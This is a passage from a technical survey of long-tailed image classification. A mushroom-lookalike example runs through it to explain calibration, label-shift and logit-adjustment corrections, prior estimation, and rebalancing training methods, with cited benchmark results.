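Complete collapse also seems unlikely in large collections of species. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) examined models trained on naturally long-tailed data, including the plant photographs in Pl@ntNet-300K, and found that the weights of classes with little data were further from the average than those of common classes. Most classes in such a collection are rare, so if their weights had merged, the average would be close to them.

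A network may also memorise its few examples of a rare class. It could label 100 training photographs correctly from incidental details, such as the moss in one and a basket in another, without learning about the ring or the cup. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) found signs of this when retraining all of CLIP's parameters on long-tailed data. Training drew together the features of pictures in the same class, but the features of new pictures from rare classes stayed scattered. Memorising would produce this pattern, but a small and unvaried set of examples might too.

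*LIFT+* (2025), a follow-up, reports that full retraining raised accuracy on common classes but severely reduced it on rare ones, even with a training penalty designed to offset the class counts. It attributes the reduction to the retrained model underestimating P(x | y) for rare classes. If this cut the likelihood ratio in the mushroom example from 20 to 2, the model would assign the deadly species a probability of 1 per cent. Switching to the woodland's prior would raise this to only 17 per cent, and the program would still label the mushroom "edible".

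### Confidence on common and rare classes

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence and finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group. It then averages these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each group.

This error grows as class counts become more unequal. Chen and Su (2023), in *Transfer Knowledge from Head to Tail*, trained networks on versions of a ten-class dataset and tested them on equal numbers of examples from each class. The error was 8.4 percentage points when the largest class was 10 times the size of the smallest, 17.4 points at 50 times and 21.8 points at 100 times. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) also reports much larger errors when classes are imbalanced.

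*Class-Distribution-Aware Calibration for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition* (Islam, Seenivasan and colleagues, 2021) found that raising the ratio of the largest class to the smallest from 10 to 100 on CIFAR-100-LT lowered accuracy from 57.6 to 38.6 per cent and raised the calibration error from 18 to 33 points. If the network was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence fell much less than its accuracy, from about 76 to 71 per cent. Some of the lost accuracy may come from less data overall, since researchers make these datasets more unequal by removing images.

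Part of the overconfidence comes from testing on a different mix of classes from the one in training. In the training mix, 200 of the 220 blurred photographs that the model labels "edible, 91 per cent" are edible, so the confidence is right. Only about 5 per cent of such photographs would be edible in a test with equal numbers of both species, and 33 per cent would be in the woodland. Chen and Su found the same pattern in real networks, which were more overconfident on equal numbers from each class than on held-out pictures with the training mix.

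Studies that separate common from rare classes disagree about which are worse calibrated. Zhong and colleagues found more overconfidence for classes with at least 20 training pictures than for those with fewer. *Enhanced Long-Tailed Recognition with Contrastive CutMix Augmentation* (2024) found overconfidence on the rarest classes too. *Fairness-Aware Multi-view Evidential Learning with Adaptive Prior* (2025) compared six existing methods on handwritten characters. All six were more accurate on common classes (93 to nearly 100 per cent) than on rare ones (63 to 77 per cent), but three had higher calibration error on the rare classes and the other three had higher error on the common classes.

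Those errors can also reflect underconfidence. One method was 98 per cent accurate on common classes but had a calibration error of 38 points, which is possible only if it was much less confident than it should have been. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that after brief extra training on some classes, CLIP was likewise underconfident on those classes but overconfident on the ones left out.

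Results can also depend on how researchers group the answers. Suppose a model labels a deadly mushroom "edible" with 91 per cent confidence. The error counts against the edible class if researchers group answers by the label given, and against the deadly class if they group them by the true species. *On the Role of Dataset Quality and Heterogeneity in Model Confidence* (2020) grouped answers by the label given and found that dividing all logits by a single number, a common way to reduce overconfidence, improved calibration for large classes but worsened it for classes with only 27 training pictures.

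For missed hazards, the important figure is the probability the model gives to the deadly species when the mushroom is deadly. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) summarises research by Wallace and Dahabreh, who found that models trained on unequal classes give the rarer class too little probability even when overall calibration looks good. They proposed scoring each class separately with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where 0 is perfect and 1 is worst. For the 220 blurred photographs, the overall score of 0.08 looks good, but the score is 0.008 for the edible mushrooms and 0.83 for the deadly ones.

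### When leaning towards the common class is right

Favouring the common species may seem rational because it reduces the model's total errors. If the model labels all 220 blurred photographs "edible", it makes 20 errors, whereas labelling them all "deadly" would make 200. A model that ignored the counts would raise 200 false alarms to catch 20 deadly mushrooms, and users might soon stop believing its warnings. *Towards Effective Collaborative Learning in Long-Tailed Recognition* (2023) describes ordinary training similarly, with a baseline network that reduced its error rate by giving pictures common labels.

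The argument is correct if the training frequencies match those where people use the program, the model has learned the features well, and all errors are equally bad. Under those conditions, choosing the label with the highest posterior probability gives the fewest errors on average. In each kind of missed hazard, a different condition fails.

The model's predictions are based on 1 deadly mushroom for every 200 edible ones, but the woodland has 1 for every 10, so "edible" is wrong for two out of three photographs like the blurred one.

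If a model has learned the features poorly, its posterior is wrong even when the class frequencies in training match those in the woodland. A model that uses a likelihood ratio of 2 when the true ratio is 20 gives the deadly species a probability of 17 per cent, where the correct figure is 67 per cent. Choosing the more probable class from the model's figures therefore does not minimise the number of errors, because it gives the harmless label when the deadly species is more likely.

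A decision rule that ignores harm can give a dangerous answer even when the frequencies and features are right. Suppose the user's woodland really does have 1 deadly mushroom for every 200 edible ones. "Edible" is then the most likely label for the user's mushroom, but there is still a 9 per cent chance that it is deadly. The rule fails because it treats all errors as equally harmful.

Li and Zhang (2025), in *Making Reliable and Flexible Decisions in Long-tailed Classification*, argue that labelling a sick patient healthy is far worse than labelling a healthy patient sick. They measure this risk with the False Head Rate, the share of items from rare classes that a model assigns to common classes. It matches the rate of missed hazards only when the rare classes are the hazardous ones and the common classes are harmless.

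The frequencies and features may again be right when the picture lacks the evidence to tell the two species apart. A view from straight above might fit both equally well, giving a likelihood ratio of 1. The posterior then equals the prior, so the deadly species has a probability of 9 per cent in the woodland, and "edible" is still the label with the fewest expected errors.

The argument also assumes that the program must choose a label from this one photograph. It could instead prompt the user for a picture of the base. If that picture showed a cup and fitted the deadly species 1,000 times better, the odds would rise from 1 to 10 to 100 to 1, and the probability from 9 to 99 per cent.

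## Correcting for class frequencies in the model's output

If a model has learned what a deadly mushroom looks like but starts from the wrong prior, a developer can correct its answers without retraining it. The model in the running example trained on 1 deadly mushroom for every 200 edible ones and gave a blurred photograph a 9 per cent chance of showing the deadly species. The user's woodland has 1 for every 10. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (2002), derived the correction from Bayes' rule. It multiplies each class's probability by the ratio of the class's new prior to its training prior:

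P_new(y | x) = P_train(y | x) × [P_new(y) / P_train(y)] / S.

S is the sum of these products over all the classes, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

The deadly species made up 1/201 of the training pictures but makes up 1/11 of the woodland's mushrooms, a share 18.3 times as large. Multiplying the model's probability of 0.091 for the deadly species by 18.3 gives 1.66. For the edible species, the ratio is 0.914, and 0.909 × 0.914 gives 0.83. Dividing each result by their sum, 2.49, gives corrected probabilities of 67 per cent deadly and 33 per cent edible.

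The sum is shorter with logarithms. The prior odds rise from 1/200 to 1/10, a factor of 20, so the developer adds log 20, about 3.0, to the log-odds. They go from −2.30 to 0.69, which is again 67 per cent. (The photograph's likelihood ratio is also 20, but only because of the numbers chosen for the example.)

The formula assumes label shift, meaning that the frequencies of the classes change but the appearance of each class does not. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, argue that this is reasonable when the class causes the appearance, as a disease causes symptoms. The assumption would fail for mushrooms if experts took the training pictures from the side, with the base dug up, and users photographed caps from above. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* adds that the assumption is especially doubtful for rare classes,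 because a handful of training pictures seldom covers the variety in new ones. The formula also cannot add a species missing from the training data, because its training prior would be zero.

### Logit adjustment

A developer who does not know the new proportions can treat all classes as equally common. Logit adjustment, in the form that Menon and colleagues proposed, does this by subtracting the logarithm of each class's training share from its logit:

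adjusted z(y) = z(y) − τ × log P_train(y).

τ (tau) sets the strength of the correction. At τ = 1 it removes the training prior completely. The deadly mushroom's score then rises by 5.3 relative to the edible one's, and the blurred photograph's probability of being deadly rises from 9 to 95 per cent.

Equal priors are the right choice for minimising balanced error, the average of the error rates of each class. *ELM* (2022) explains that measuring balanced error amounts to scoring the model on a test where every class is equally common. *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) shows that subtracting the log prior gives the best possible scores for such a test if the original scores were accurate for the training data.

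In the collection of 100 deadly and 20,000 edible mushrooms, labelling all the blurred photographs "edible" causes 20 errors, and labelling them all "deadly" causes 200. If the model is right about the rest, the first choice has error rates of 20 per cent for the deadly species and zero for the edible one, which average to a balanced error of 10 per cent. The second has error rates of zero for the deadly species and 1 per cent for the edible one, a balanced error of 0.5 per cent.

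Balanced error weights every species equally regardless of harm, so mistakes on a rare harmless toadstool count as much as mistakes on a deadly *Amanita*. If a hazardous species is more common than its harmless lookalike, logit adjustment lowers its score relative to the lookalike's and can cause the classifier to miss more hazards.

A strength τ between 0 and 1 removes part of the training prior. This is equivalent to assuming that each class's prior is proportional to its training share raised to the power 1 − τ. With τ = 0.5, the assumed ratio of edible to deadly mushrooms falls from 200 to about 14, and the blurred photograph has a 59 per cent chance of being deadly. *Long-Tail Temporal Action Segmentation with Group-wise Temporal Logit Adjustment* (2024) describes τ as a trade-off between balanced error and ordinary error, which common classes dominate. Developers usually choose τ by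 trying several values on held-out labelled pictures, so the value they choose depends on the mix of classes in those pictures.

Menon and colleagues also put the adjustment inside the loss, the penalty that training reduces. They add τ × log P_train(y) to each logit during training and leave it out when the model is in use. Because the added term already accounts for the class frequencies, the network learns logits that do not include them. On a training picture of the deadly mushroom, the term gives the edible label an advantage of 5.3. Training therefore widens the gap between the two labels' own logits until the deadly label leads by well over 5.3. According to *Rethinking the Bias of Foundation Model under Long-tailed Distribution* (2025), adjusting the loss can work better than adjusting a finished model.

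A team in the SnakeCLEF 2022 contest tried both versions on 318,532 photographs of 1,572 snake species. The contest scored entries by macro F1, which combines each species' recall with its precision (the share of the pictures given that species' name that really show it) and averages the result over all species. *Solutions for Fine-grained and Long-tailed Snake Species Recognition in SnakeCLEF 2022* reports a score of 74.19 per cent without adjustment, 78.01 per cent with the adjusted loss and 78.57 per cent with adjustment after training. The team set τ to 0.55, which amounts to assuming that the most common species is about 25 times as common as the rarest. In the training images, it is nearly 1,300 times as common.

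A gain of about four points is useful, but the team warns that it could not run strictly controlled comparisons because the contest limited submissions. Macro F1 also gives venomous and harmless species equal weight, so the gain may have come mostly from harmless species.

### Estimating how common each class is in use

Lipton and colleagues describe an imaginary clinic whose model was trained on X-rays from patients of whom 0.1 per cent had pneumonia. In January the model suddenly classifies 5 per cent of patients as having pneumonia. The true share may be higher, because the model still applies the old 0.1 per cent prior to doubtful cases. The clinic has thousands of new X-rays but no confirmed diagnoses, much as the developer of a mushroom app has photographs from users who don't know the species.

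Saerens and colleagues estimate the new prior from such unlabelled data with expectation-maximisation (EM), a general method that alternates between two calculations:

1. Take the training frequencies as the first estimate of the new prior.
2. Use the label-shift formula with the current estimate to correct the model's probabilities for every new picture.
3. Average the corrected probabilities for each class, and take these averages as the new estimate.
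4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

Suppose users upload 1,100 photographs from the woodland, 100 of them deadly. The same kind of blur affects 20 of the deadly ones and 10 of the edible ones, and the model is certain and right about the rest. On the first pass, the model gives each of the 30 blurred photographs a 9 per cent chance of being deadly, so together they add nearly 3 to the 80 clear deadly ones. The estimated deadly share, which comes mostly from the clear photographs, is therefore 7.5 per cent. Using that share as the prior gives each blurred photograph a 62 per cent chance of being deadly, which raises the estimate to 9.0 per cent. Further passes bring the estimate to the true share of 9.1 per cent and each blurred photograph's chance of being deadly to 67 per cent.

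An older method needs only the labels that the model gives. It starts from a confusion matrix, a table of how often the model gives each label to members of each true class, which the developer measures on held-out labelled pictures. Under label shift these rates stay the same in use. Suppose the model labels 80 per cent of deadly mushrooms and 1 per cent of edible ones "deadly". If s is the unknown share of deadly mushrooms among the uploads, the share that the model labels "deadly" should be

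0.80 × s + 0.01 × (1 − s).

If the model labels 8.2 per cent of the uploads "deadly", the true deadly share, s, must be 9.1 per cent. With more classes, each label gives one equation, and a computer solves them together. Lipton and colleagues proved that the estimates approach the true shares as the data grow, even if the model's confidence is badly calibrated.

Saerens and colleagues compared the two methods on three medical datasets. They trained small neural networks on equal numbers from two classes, then tested them on data in which one class made up only 20 per cent:

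| Dataset | Share estimated by EM (%) | Share estimated by confusion matrix (%) | Accuracy without correction (%) | Accuracy after EM (%) | Accuracy with the true prior (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 24.8 | 31.3 | 67.4 | 76.3 | 78.3 |
| Breast cancer | 18.0 | 26.2 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 92.6 |
| Liver disorders | 24.6 | 21.5 | 68.0 | 75.7 | 79.1 |

EM came closer to the true share on two of the three, and correcting with its estimates recovered much of the accuracy that the true prior would have given. These gains don't show that fewer hazards were missed, because the correction lowered the rarer class's prior from 50 to 20 per cent. The networks therefore gave that class's label less often, and its recall could only stay the same or fall.

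EM depends on the model's probabilities. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that EM is sure to reach the true prior only if the model is completely calibrated, and that the model must also be reasonably accurate. Dividing all logits by one number is a common way to improve calibration, but it may not be enough. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) found that the model's average predictions still differ from the true class proportions after this step, and therefore adds a correction for this bias. The confusion-matrix method can work with a poorly calibrated model, but it fails when the model cannot tell two classes apart, because many different mixes of the two would then produce the same predicted labels.

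Both methods are least reliable for very rare classes. Suppose the deadly species makes up 1 in 10,000 uploads. A batch of 1,000 will usually contain none, and EM will move its prior for the species towards zero. If the developer keeps that prior, the formula may label the next deadly mushroom "edible" even when the photograph is fairly clear. An overconfident model can also make EM overestimate a rare class. If the model confidently mistakes one edible mushroom in 1,000 for the deadly species, EM will estimate about 11 deadly mushrooms in a batch of 10,000 that contains one.

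The confusion-matrix method can give a negative share. With the rates above, the model should label about 10 of 1,000 edible mushrooms "deadly". If by chance it labels only 7, the equation gives a share of −0.4 per cent. Lipton and colleagues replace negative values with zero when they use the estimates to retrain a model. Using a zero to correct a finished model's output would rule the species out. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes a variant that penalises estimates that are far from the training frequencies. This prevents extreme estimates, but it tends to keep a rare class near its training frequency even when that frequency is wrong for the new data.

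A model may also never predict a rare label, which leaves the equations without a unique solution. Lipton and colleagues suggest using the model's probabilities instead of its labels, or merging classes. Merging the deadly species with its edible lookalike would hide the deadly species' own frequency, which is the figure that matters here. Even for a perfect classifier, making the rarest class ten times rarer in the labelled data raises their upper limit on the squared estimation error about a hundredfold. They recommend collecting equal numbers of each class where possible.

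For a species this rare, a field survey would probably give a better prior than a batch of uploads. When classes are common enough for their frequencies to be estimated, a developer should first check whether those frequencies have changed. Saerens and colleagues provide a statistical test for this, since applying the correction when frequencies had not changed slightly lowered accuracy in their experiments.

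### The prior a model has actually learned

The formula also requires the prior that the model learned in training, which may differ from the class counts. Bhat and colleagues found that a network's learned prior favoured common classes even more than the counts did (see the previous section). They suggest that deep networks overfit common classes and that training seldom finds the best possible solution.

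Prior2Posterior adjusts the logits with the model's learned prior (the average probability it gives each class over the training pictures) instead of the class counts. The two would match if the model had learned the training data perfectly.

When the largest class in CIFAR-100-LT was 200 times the size of the smallest, adjusting by class counts raised accuracy from 43.4 to 48.7 per cent, and Prior2Posterior raised it to 49.6. At a ratio of 10 to 1, the two corrections differed by only 0.1 points. Either correction therefore gave most of the benefit. The test sets had equal numbers of each class, so these figures measure balanced accuracy.

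The choice matters more for models that have already trained with an adjusted loss. These models have lost most of their preference for common classes, so subtracting the full counts would correct them twice. Bhat and colleagues found that doing so lowered accuracy on ImageNet-LT, whereas their method raised one network's accuracy from 53.8 to 54.7 per cent. On a ten-class dataset with a class imbalance ratio of 200 to 1, their method raised accuracy from 80.8 to 85.8 per cent. Across twelve published models, gains ranged from 0.2 to 1.7 points.

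Averaging the model's predicted probabilities over training pictures is unreliable if the model has memorised them. It would then give nearly 100 per cent to the right class for each one, so the averages would match the class counts no matter how strongly the model favoured common classes on new pictures. For models trained with an adjusted loss, Bhat and colleagues combine the estimate from training pictures with one from held-out pictures, which worked better than either alone.

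Outsiders cannot correct for class frequencies in the output of a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data for others to adapt, if its maker keeps the training data secret. Counting captions in a public collection is a poor substitute. Wen and colleagues found that how often CLIP predicts a class correlates only weakly with class frequency, so subtracting the full logarithm of the caption counts could overcorrect.

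*Generalized Logit Adjustment* (2023) estimates the hidden prior from the model's outputs instead. One version uses labelled pictures from the user's own task to search for the prior that gives the fewest errors when subtracted from the logits. Subtracting the true prior provably does at least as well as any other way of reworking the model's outputs, so the search should lead towards it. The other version records the model's average predicted probabilities for pictures of each true class. It then looks for a mix of classes for which the model's average prediction would exactly match the mix.

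A developer often has both the original model and a version trained further on a smaller, long-tailed collection. The two models have different class priors. The second model's prior can be counted from that collection, but the original model's is hidden. *Rethinking the Bias of Foundation Model under Long-tailed Distribution* explains that generalized logit adjustment removes each model's prior from its logits and then combines the two sets. This works best when the models make different mistakes.

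Estimating a hidden prior still requires labelled pictures of every class. With three photographs of a deadly mushroom, a wide range of priors would fit about equally well. The estimate also requires the model's scores, which a chat service that returns only text does not provide.

### When the right correction depends on the rival class

All these methods give a class the same advantage on every picture, which is enough if the class prior is the only problem. Li, Cheung and Lu (2022) point out in *Long-tailed Visual Recognition via Gaussian Clouded Logit Adjustment* that training on long-tailed data also squeezes the features of rare classes into a smaller space than those of common classes, and that shifting the scores afterwards cannot undo this.

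*Beyond Logit Adjustment* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a model trained on far more cats than leopards. The model gives "leopard" a probability of 44 per cent on a clear picture of a leopard, 30 per cent on a distant, partly hidden leopard, and 33 per cent on a picture of a cat. Raising the leopard logit by 0.25 corrects the clear picture. The distant leopard needs an increase of more than 0.85, but anything above 0.71 makes the model label the cat a leopard. No single offset gets all three right, because the model gives "leopard" a higher probability for the cat than for the distant leopard.

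A fixed offset provably fails whenever one picture should get label u and another label v, but the model's score for u, relative to v, is no higher on the first picture than on the second. This would happen if a model scored "deadly" higher, relative to "edible", for an edible mushroom with a torn cap edge than for a deadly one with a blurred ring.

Their method, REPAIR, takes the ten labels with the highest scores and ranks them again using

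new score(y) = z(y) + a(y) + ℓ(x, y).

The term a(y) is a fixed offset for each class, as in logit adjustment, but REPAIR learns it from held-out labelled examples instead of computing it from counts. An estimate from two or three examples is unreliable, so REPAIR moves the offsets of rare classes towards the average offset of a group of classes with similar frequencies.

The pairwise term, ℓ(x, y), compares label y with each of the other nine and averages the results. Each comparison uses the gap between the two scores, the gap between their ranks, the ratio of their probabilities and the ratio of their training counts. In most of the tests, the comparison also used a measure of how alike the two classes are, such as the distance between two species in the tree of life or the overlap between two diseases' symptoms. REPAIR learns one set of weights for these features and uses it for every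 pair. Fitting takes under 30 seconds on one processor and leaves the original model unchanged.

REPAIR works from the model's scores and does not examine the picture again. If a deadly mushroom and an edible one produce the same scores, it gives them the same answer, so it cannot correct for a ring on the stem that the model failed to detect. In the illustration, these features can separate the three pictures only because the shortlist includes labels other than "cat" and "leopard".

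Wang and colleagues tested REPAIR on nine datasets. The table shows the five that involve pictures or rare diseases. Its last four columns give accuracy on the rarer classes (the least frequent 80 per cent), counting only cases in which the right label was among the model's top ten:

| Dataset | Right label in top ten (%) | No correction (%) | Logit adjustment (%) | Learned offsets only (%) | REPAIR (%) |
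|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist 2018 (species) | 37.8 | 37.5 | 41.7 | 41.1 | 42.2 |
| ImageNet-LT (objects) | 76.7 | 47.4 | 59.5 | 59.9 | 60.8 |
| Places-LT (scenes) | 75.3 | 46.3 | 47.9 | 46.9 | 48.2 |
| GMDB (rare diseases, faces) | 51.6 | 62.9 | 78.8 | 78.5 | 79.6 |
| RareBench (rare diseases, text) | 42.3 | 41.2 | 52.9 | 54.1 | 81.2 |

On the first four datasets, REPAIR beat ordinary logit adjustment by about a point or less, or slightly more on ImageNet-LT. Logit adjustment's fixed offsets alone achieved most of REPAIR's gain. REPAIR improved accuracy on rare classes but lowered it on ImageNet-LT's common classes, from 76.7 to 65.7 per cent.

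The results look better on a measure closer to the problem of lookalikes. Wang and colleagues counted how often each method moved the right label above the strongest wrong one in cases that the original model got wrong. On the face photographs in GMDB, logit adjustment did so in 42 per cent of cases and REPAIR in 51 per cent. On iNaturalist the figures were only 10 and 14 per cent, so the right species usually stayed below the strongest wrong one even after the correction.

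The large gain on RareBench is based on 32 cases. Accuracy on these cases, over both common and rare diseases, was 59.4 per cent without correction, 66.2 per cent with learned offsets and 85.6 per cent with REPAIR. The 95 per cent confidence interval for REPAIR's advantage over learned offsets is 6 to 31 percentage points, so an advantage is likely but its size is very uncertain. When the count includes cases in which the right disease was not in the top ten, REPAIR ranked the right disease first in 36.2 per cent of cases, compared with 25.1 per cent without correction.

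The model had trained on face photographs, but RareBench gave it only written symptoms and a blank image. Wang and colleagues attribute the gain partly to this unfamiliar input, which made the model's scores erratic, and partly to the symptom-overlap feature, which gave REPAIR information that the model lacked. On GMDB, removing that feature changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points.

The feature did change which other diseases appeared near the top of the list. One GMDB patient had Kabuki syndrome, a genetic condition that shares facial, heart and developmental signs with another, CHARGE syndrome. The original model ranked CHARGE fifth and Kabuki eighth. Logit adjustment moved Kabuki to first but dropped CHARGE to seventh. REPAIR put Kabuki first and CHARGE second, where a doctor checking the most likely alternatives would see it.

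## Training methods that help a model learn rare classes

Correcting a model's scores cannot recover a feature the model never learned, such as a mushroom's ring or cup, so learning that feature requires different training. Some training methods give the model new information about such features, but many only change how much each existing photograph counts during training.

### Changing how much each photograph counts

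Each training photograph pushes on the model's logits, and these pushes together form the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the model. The upward push on the correct class's logit is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model currently gives that class.

Resampling changes how often each photograph gets to push. Kang and his co-authors put the usual schemes into one formula: Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, give the chance of drawing a photograph from class j as

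P(j) = n(j)^q / (sum of n^q over all classes),

where n is the number of photographs in a class. With q = 1, the draws follow the natural counts. With q = 0, every class has the same chance, so in a collection of 100 deadly and 20,000 edible mushrooms, each deadly photograph comes up 200 times as often as each edible one. With q = 1/2, edible draws outnumber deadly ones by about 14 to 1.

A class-weighted loss leaves the draws alone and multiplies all the pushes from a rare class's photographs. Take the 220 blurred photographs from the earlier example, 20 deadly and 200 edible, which the model cannot tell apart. If each deadly photograph has a weight of 200, the pushes on the deadly logit balance when

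200 × 20 × (1 − p) = 200 × p,

which gives p = 95 per cent instead of 9. Full logit adjustment gives the same figure. The weights have cancelled the class counts, but the photographs still fit the deadly species only 20 times better than the edible one, and the model knows nothing new about either.

Resampling can make the features worse, because it repeats the background, such as the moss or the basket, along with the mushroom. *A Systematic Review on Long-Tailed Learning* (Zhang, Almpanidis and colleagues, 2024) describes research in which sampling all classes equally produced good features only when the content of the pictures was closely tied to their labels. Otherwise, sampling classes at their natural frequencies worked better. The review also covers a remedy that cuts out the rare object and pastes it onto backgrounds from common classes. Pasting a deadly mushroom onto a hundred backgrounds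 breaks its association with one patch of moss. But it adds no new views of the mushroom's ring, and it erases any true link between the species and its habitat.

Margin losses make the training task harder for rare classes. The best known, LDAM (label-distribution-aware margin, 2019), subtracts a margin proportional to 1/n^(1/4) from the correct class's logit before calculating the penalty. The deadly species' margin is therefore about 3.8 times the edible one's. Subtracting it lowers p, so the upward push of 1 − p stays large until the deadly logit leads by more than the margin. The model has to keep separating photographs it already labels correctly, which it might do by starting to use the ring or by memorising the photographs more thoroughly.

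Seesaw loss, a 2021 method for finding and outlining objects in pictures, adjusts training for each pair of classes. When a photograph of a common class pushes a rare class's logit down, the loss divides that push by the ratio of their counts raised to the power 0.8. If edible mushrooms outnumber deadly ones 200 to 1 in the training data, each edible photograph pushes the deadly logit down with about a seventieth of the usual force. A second factor strengthens the push again if the model currently scores the wrong class above the right one. This suits lookalikes better than a single weight per class, but both factors are calculated from counts and current scores, not from the picture itself. Some downward push is still useful, because it lets edible photographs teach the model that a mushroom with a long root and no ring is not the deadly one.

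### Weights that stop working

The 95 per cent figure above is based on the assumption that the model cannot tell the blurred photographs apart. A large network often can, because it has enough parameters to memorise them. Once it gives a training photograph from the deadly class a probability near 100 per cent of being deadly, the push of 1 − p is close to zero, and remains very small even when multiplied by 200.

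Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether the effect of class weights lasts through training. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 small photographs of each, with weights ranging from 256 to 1 in favour of cats to 256 to 1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test pictures the networks labelled as dogs, but after 1,000 passes through the data this effect had mostly disappeared. On a typical test picture, 82 per cent of the differently weighted models agreed on the label, compared with 78 per cent of networks that differed only in their random starting values. The first figure compares majority votes over nine networks, which tends to raise agreement. The weights also lost their effect in a language model trained to recognise paraphrases.

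This probably happens because a network that can label every training example correctly doesn't have to misclassify examples of one class to get another right. Theorists had already shown that long training of simpler, linear models moves the boundary between classes as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side, so its position depends on where those examples lie and not on their weights. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later gave a formal account of the effect.

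Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, and batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, preserved part of the weighting's influence. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not. The effective weight of a deadly mushroom therefore depends on settings the developer chose for other reasons, so a weight of 200 in the code is no evidence that the finished model misses fewer deadly mushrooms.

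### Learning features first and rebalancing afterwards

Kang and colleagues asked whether rebalancing improves the features or only the last layer. They first trained the whole network on examples sampled at their natural frequencies, usually for 90 passes through the data. Then they froze the features, reset the last layer and retrained it for 10 passes, sampling every class equally. They also tried second stages that needed less computation, such as shrinking the large weights of common classes, or dropping the last layer and choosing the class whose average features were closest to the picture's.

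Sampling classes at their natural frequencies produced the best features, which surprised many researchers because most earlier methods had rebalanced the whole network. A plausible explanation is that classes share features. Mushrooms in the button mushroom's genus have rings, as the deadly species does, so thousands of pictures of them can teach a network to detect a ring. The second stage then only has to connect the ring to the deadly species. Sampling all classes equally from the start would have replaced many of those pictures with repeats of the same few pictures of rare classes.

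On ImageNet-LT, the two-stage method scored 58.8 per cent on common classes and 26.1 per cent on rare ones, according to *LIFT+*. A similar network with ordinary training scored 64.0 and 5.8 per cent. The second stage clearly recovered a lot of information that the features already contained, but it cannot recover a feature that the first stage never learned. For example, the first stage could fail to learn the cup at the base if no common class in the collection has one.

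### Current results on common and rare classes

The methods above date mostly from 2018 to 2021. Researchers still use their losses, but usually start from a pretrained model such as CLIP. *LIFT+* trains only a set of added parameters, under 1 per cent of the total, and leaves the rest of CLIP unchanged. It also trained the same model with several losses, which makes its comparison of them unusually clean.

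*VICAL* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model from scratch with three branches that share their early layers, and averages the branches' answers. Training rewards each branch for giving the same answer when the picture is distorted or shrunk. *CUE* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) starts from CLIP and adds extra labels for related classes.

In the table, common classes have more than 100 training pictures and rare ones fewer than 20. Each test set has the same number of pictures for every class.

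| Starting point and method | ImageNet-LT, common (%) | ImageNet-LT, rare (%) | iNaturalist 2018, common (%) | iNaturalist 2018, rare (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, two stages | 58.8 | 26.1 | 69.0 | 63.2 |
| From scratch, VICAL | not given | not given | 75.5 | 77.3 |
| CLIP, ordinary loss | 86.0 | 43.3 | 82.8 | 71.2 |
| CLIP, margin loss (LDAM) | 86.1 | 35.0 | 84.2 | 72.9 |
| CLIP, class-weighted loss | 82.2 | 63.5 | 73.5 | 79.3 |
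| CLIP, logit-adjusted loss | 81.0 | 73.4 | 74.4 | 82.3 |
| CLIP, CUE | 80.3 | 73.0 | 73.4 | 81.7 |

VICAL's overall accuracy on ImageNet-LT was 62.9 per cent. The four rows between VICAL and CUE come from *LIFT+*, which averages predictions over several crops of each test picture. This averaging adds about a percentage point to accuracy, so the small gap between CUE and the logit-adjusted loss is weak evidence that either method is better.

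Those four rows, where only the loss differs, show the trade-off. Moving from the ordinary to the logit-adjusted loss raised accuracy on ImageNet-LT by 30 points for rare classes and lowered it by 5 for common ones. On iNaturalist, accuracy rose by 11 points for rare species and fell by 8 for common ones.

The margin loss did worse than the ordinary loss on ImageNet-LT's rare classes, and its results vary on other datasets too. *Benchmarking NACTI Species Recognition in Long-Tailed Regimes* (2026) trained models on camera-trap photographs of North American wildlife. A margin loss with a learning-rate schedule gave the best results on outside collections dominated by rare species, but this combination could sharply reduce accuracy on common species in another collection.

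Better starting features can improve accuracy on rare classes without reducing it on common ones. *LIFT+* sets each class's initial weights in the last layer from CLIP's features for the class name, instead of from random numbers. On ImageNet-LT, this raised rare-class accuracy from 64.4 to 73.4 per cent, while common-class accuracy stayed at about 81 per cent. The names added information that the few pictures lacked, but a Latin species name that rarely appeared in CLIP's training data would add less. This may partly explain why CLIP's advantage over training from scratch is much smaller on iNaturalist, where VICAL comes within five points of the best CLIP result on rare species.

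General pretraining can fail to help when the images look nothing like those on the web. Chen and Su (2026), in *SciLT*, fine-tuned CLIP on chest X-rays. With the ordinary loss, it recognised none of the test images from the rarest classes. The logit-adjusted loss raised accuracy on those classes to 11.3 per cent but cut accuracy on common classes from 31.9 to 15.6 per cent. A small network trained from scratch with the same adjusted loss averaged 24.6 per cent across all classes, compared with 20.8 per cent for CLIP.

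Neither VICAL nor CUE was designed for dangerous lookalikes, and both have features that could make lookalikes harder to tell apart. VICAL discourages the model from relying on fine detail, on the grounds that such detail is often accidental in a class with few pictures. But fine detail, such as a thin ring on a mushroom's stem, may also be what distinguishes a hazard, and on ImageNet-LT and iNaturalist the shrunken pictures are only 96 pixels across.

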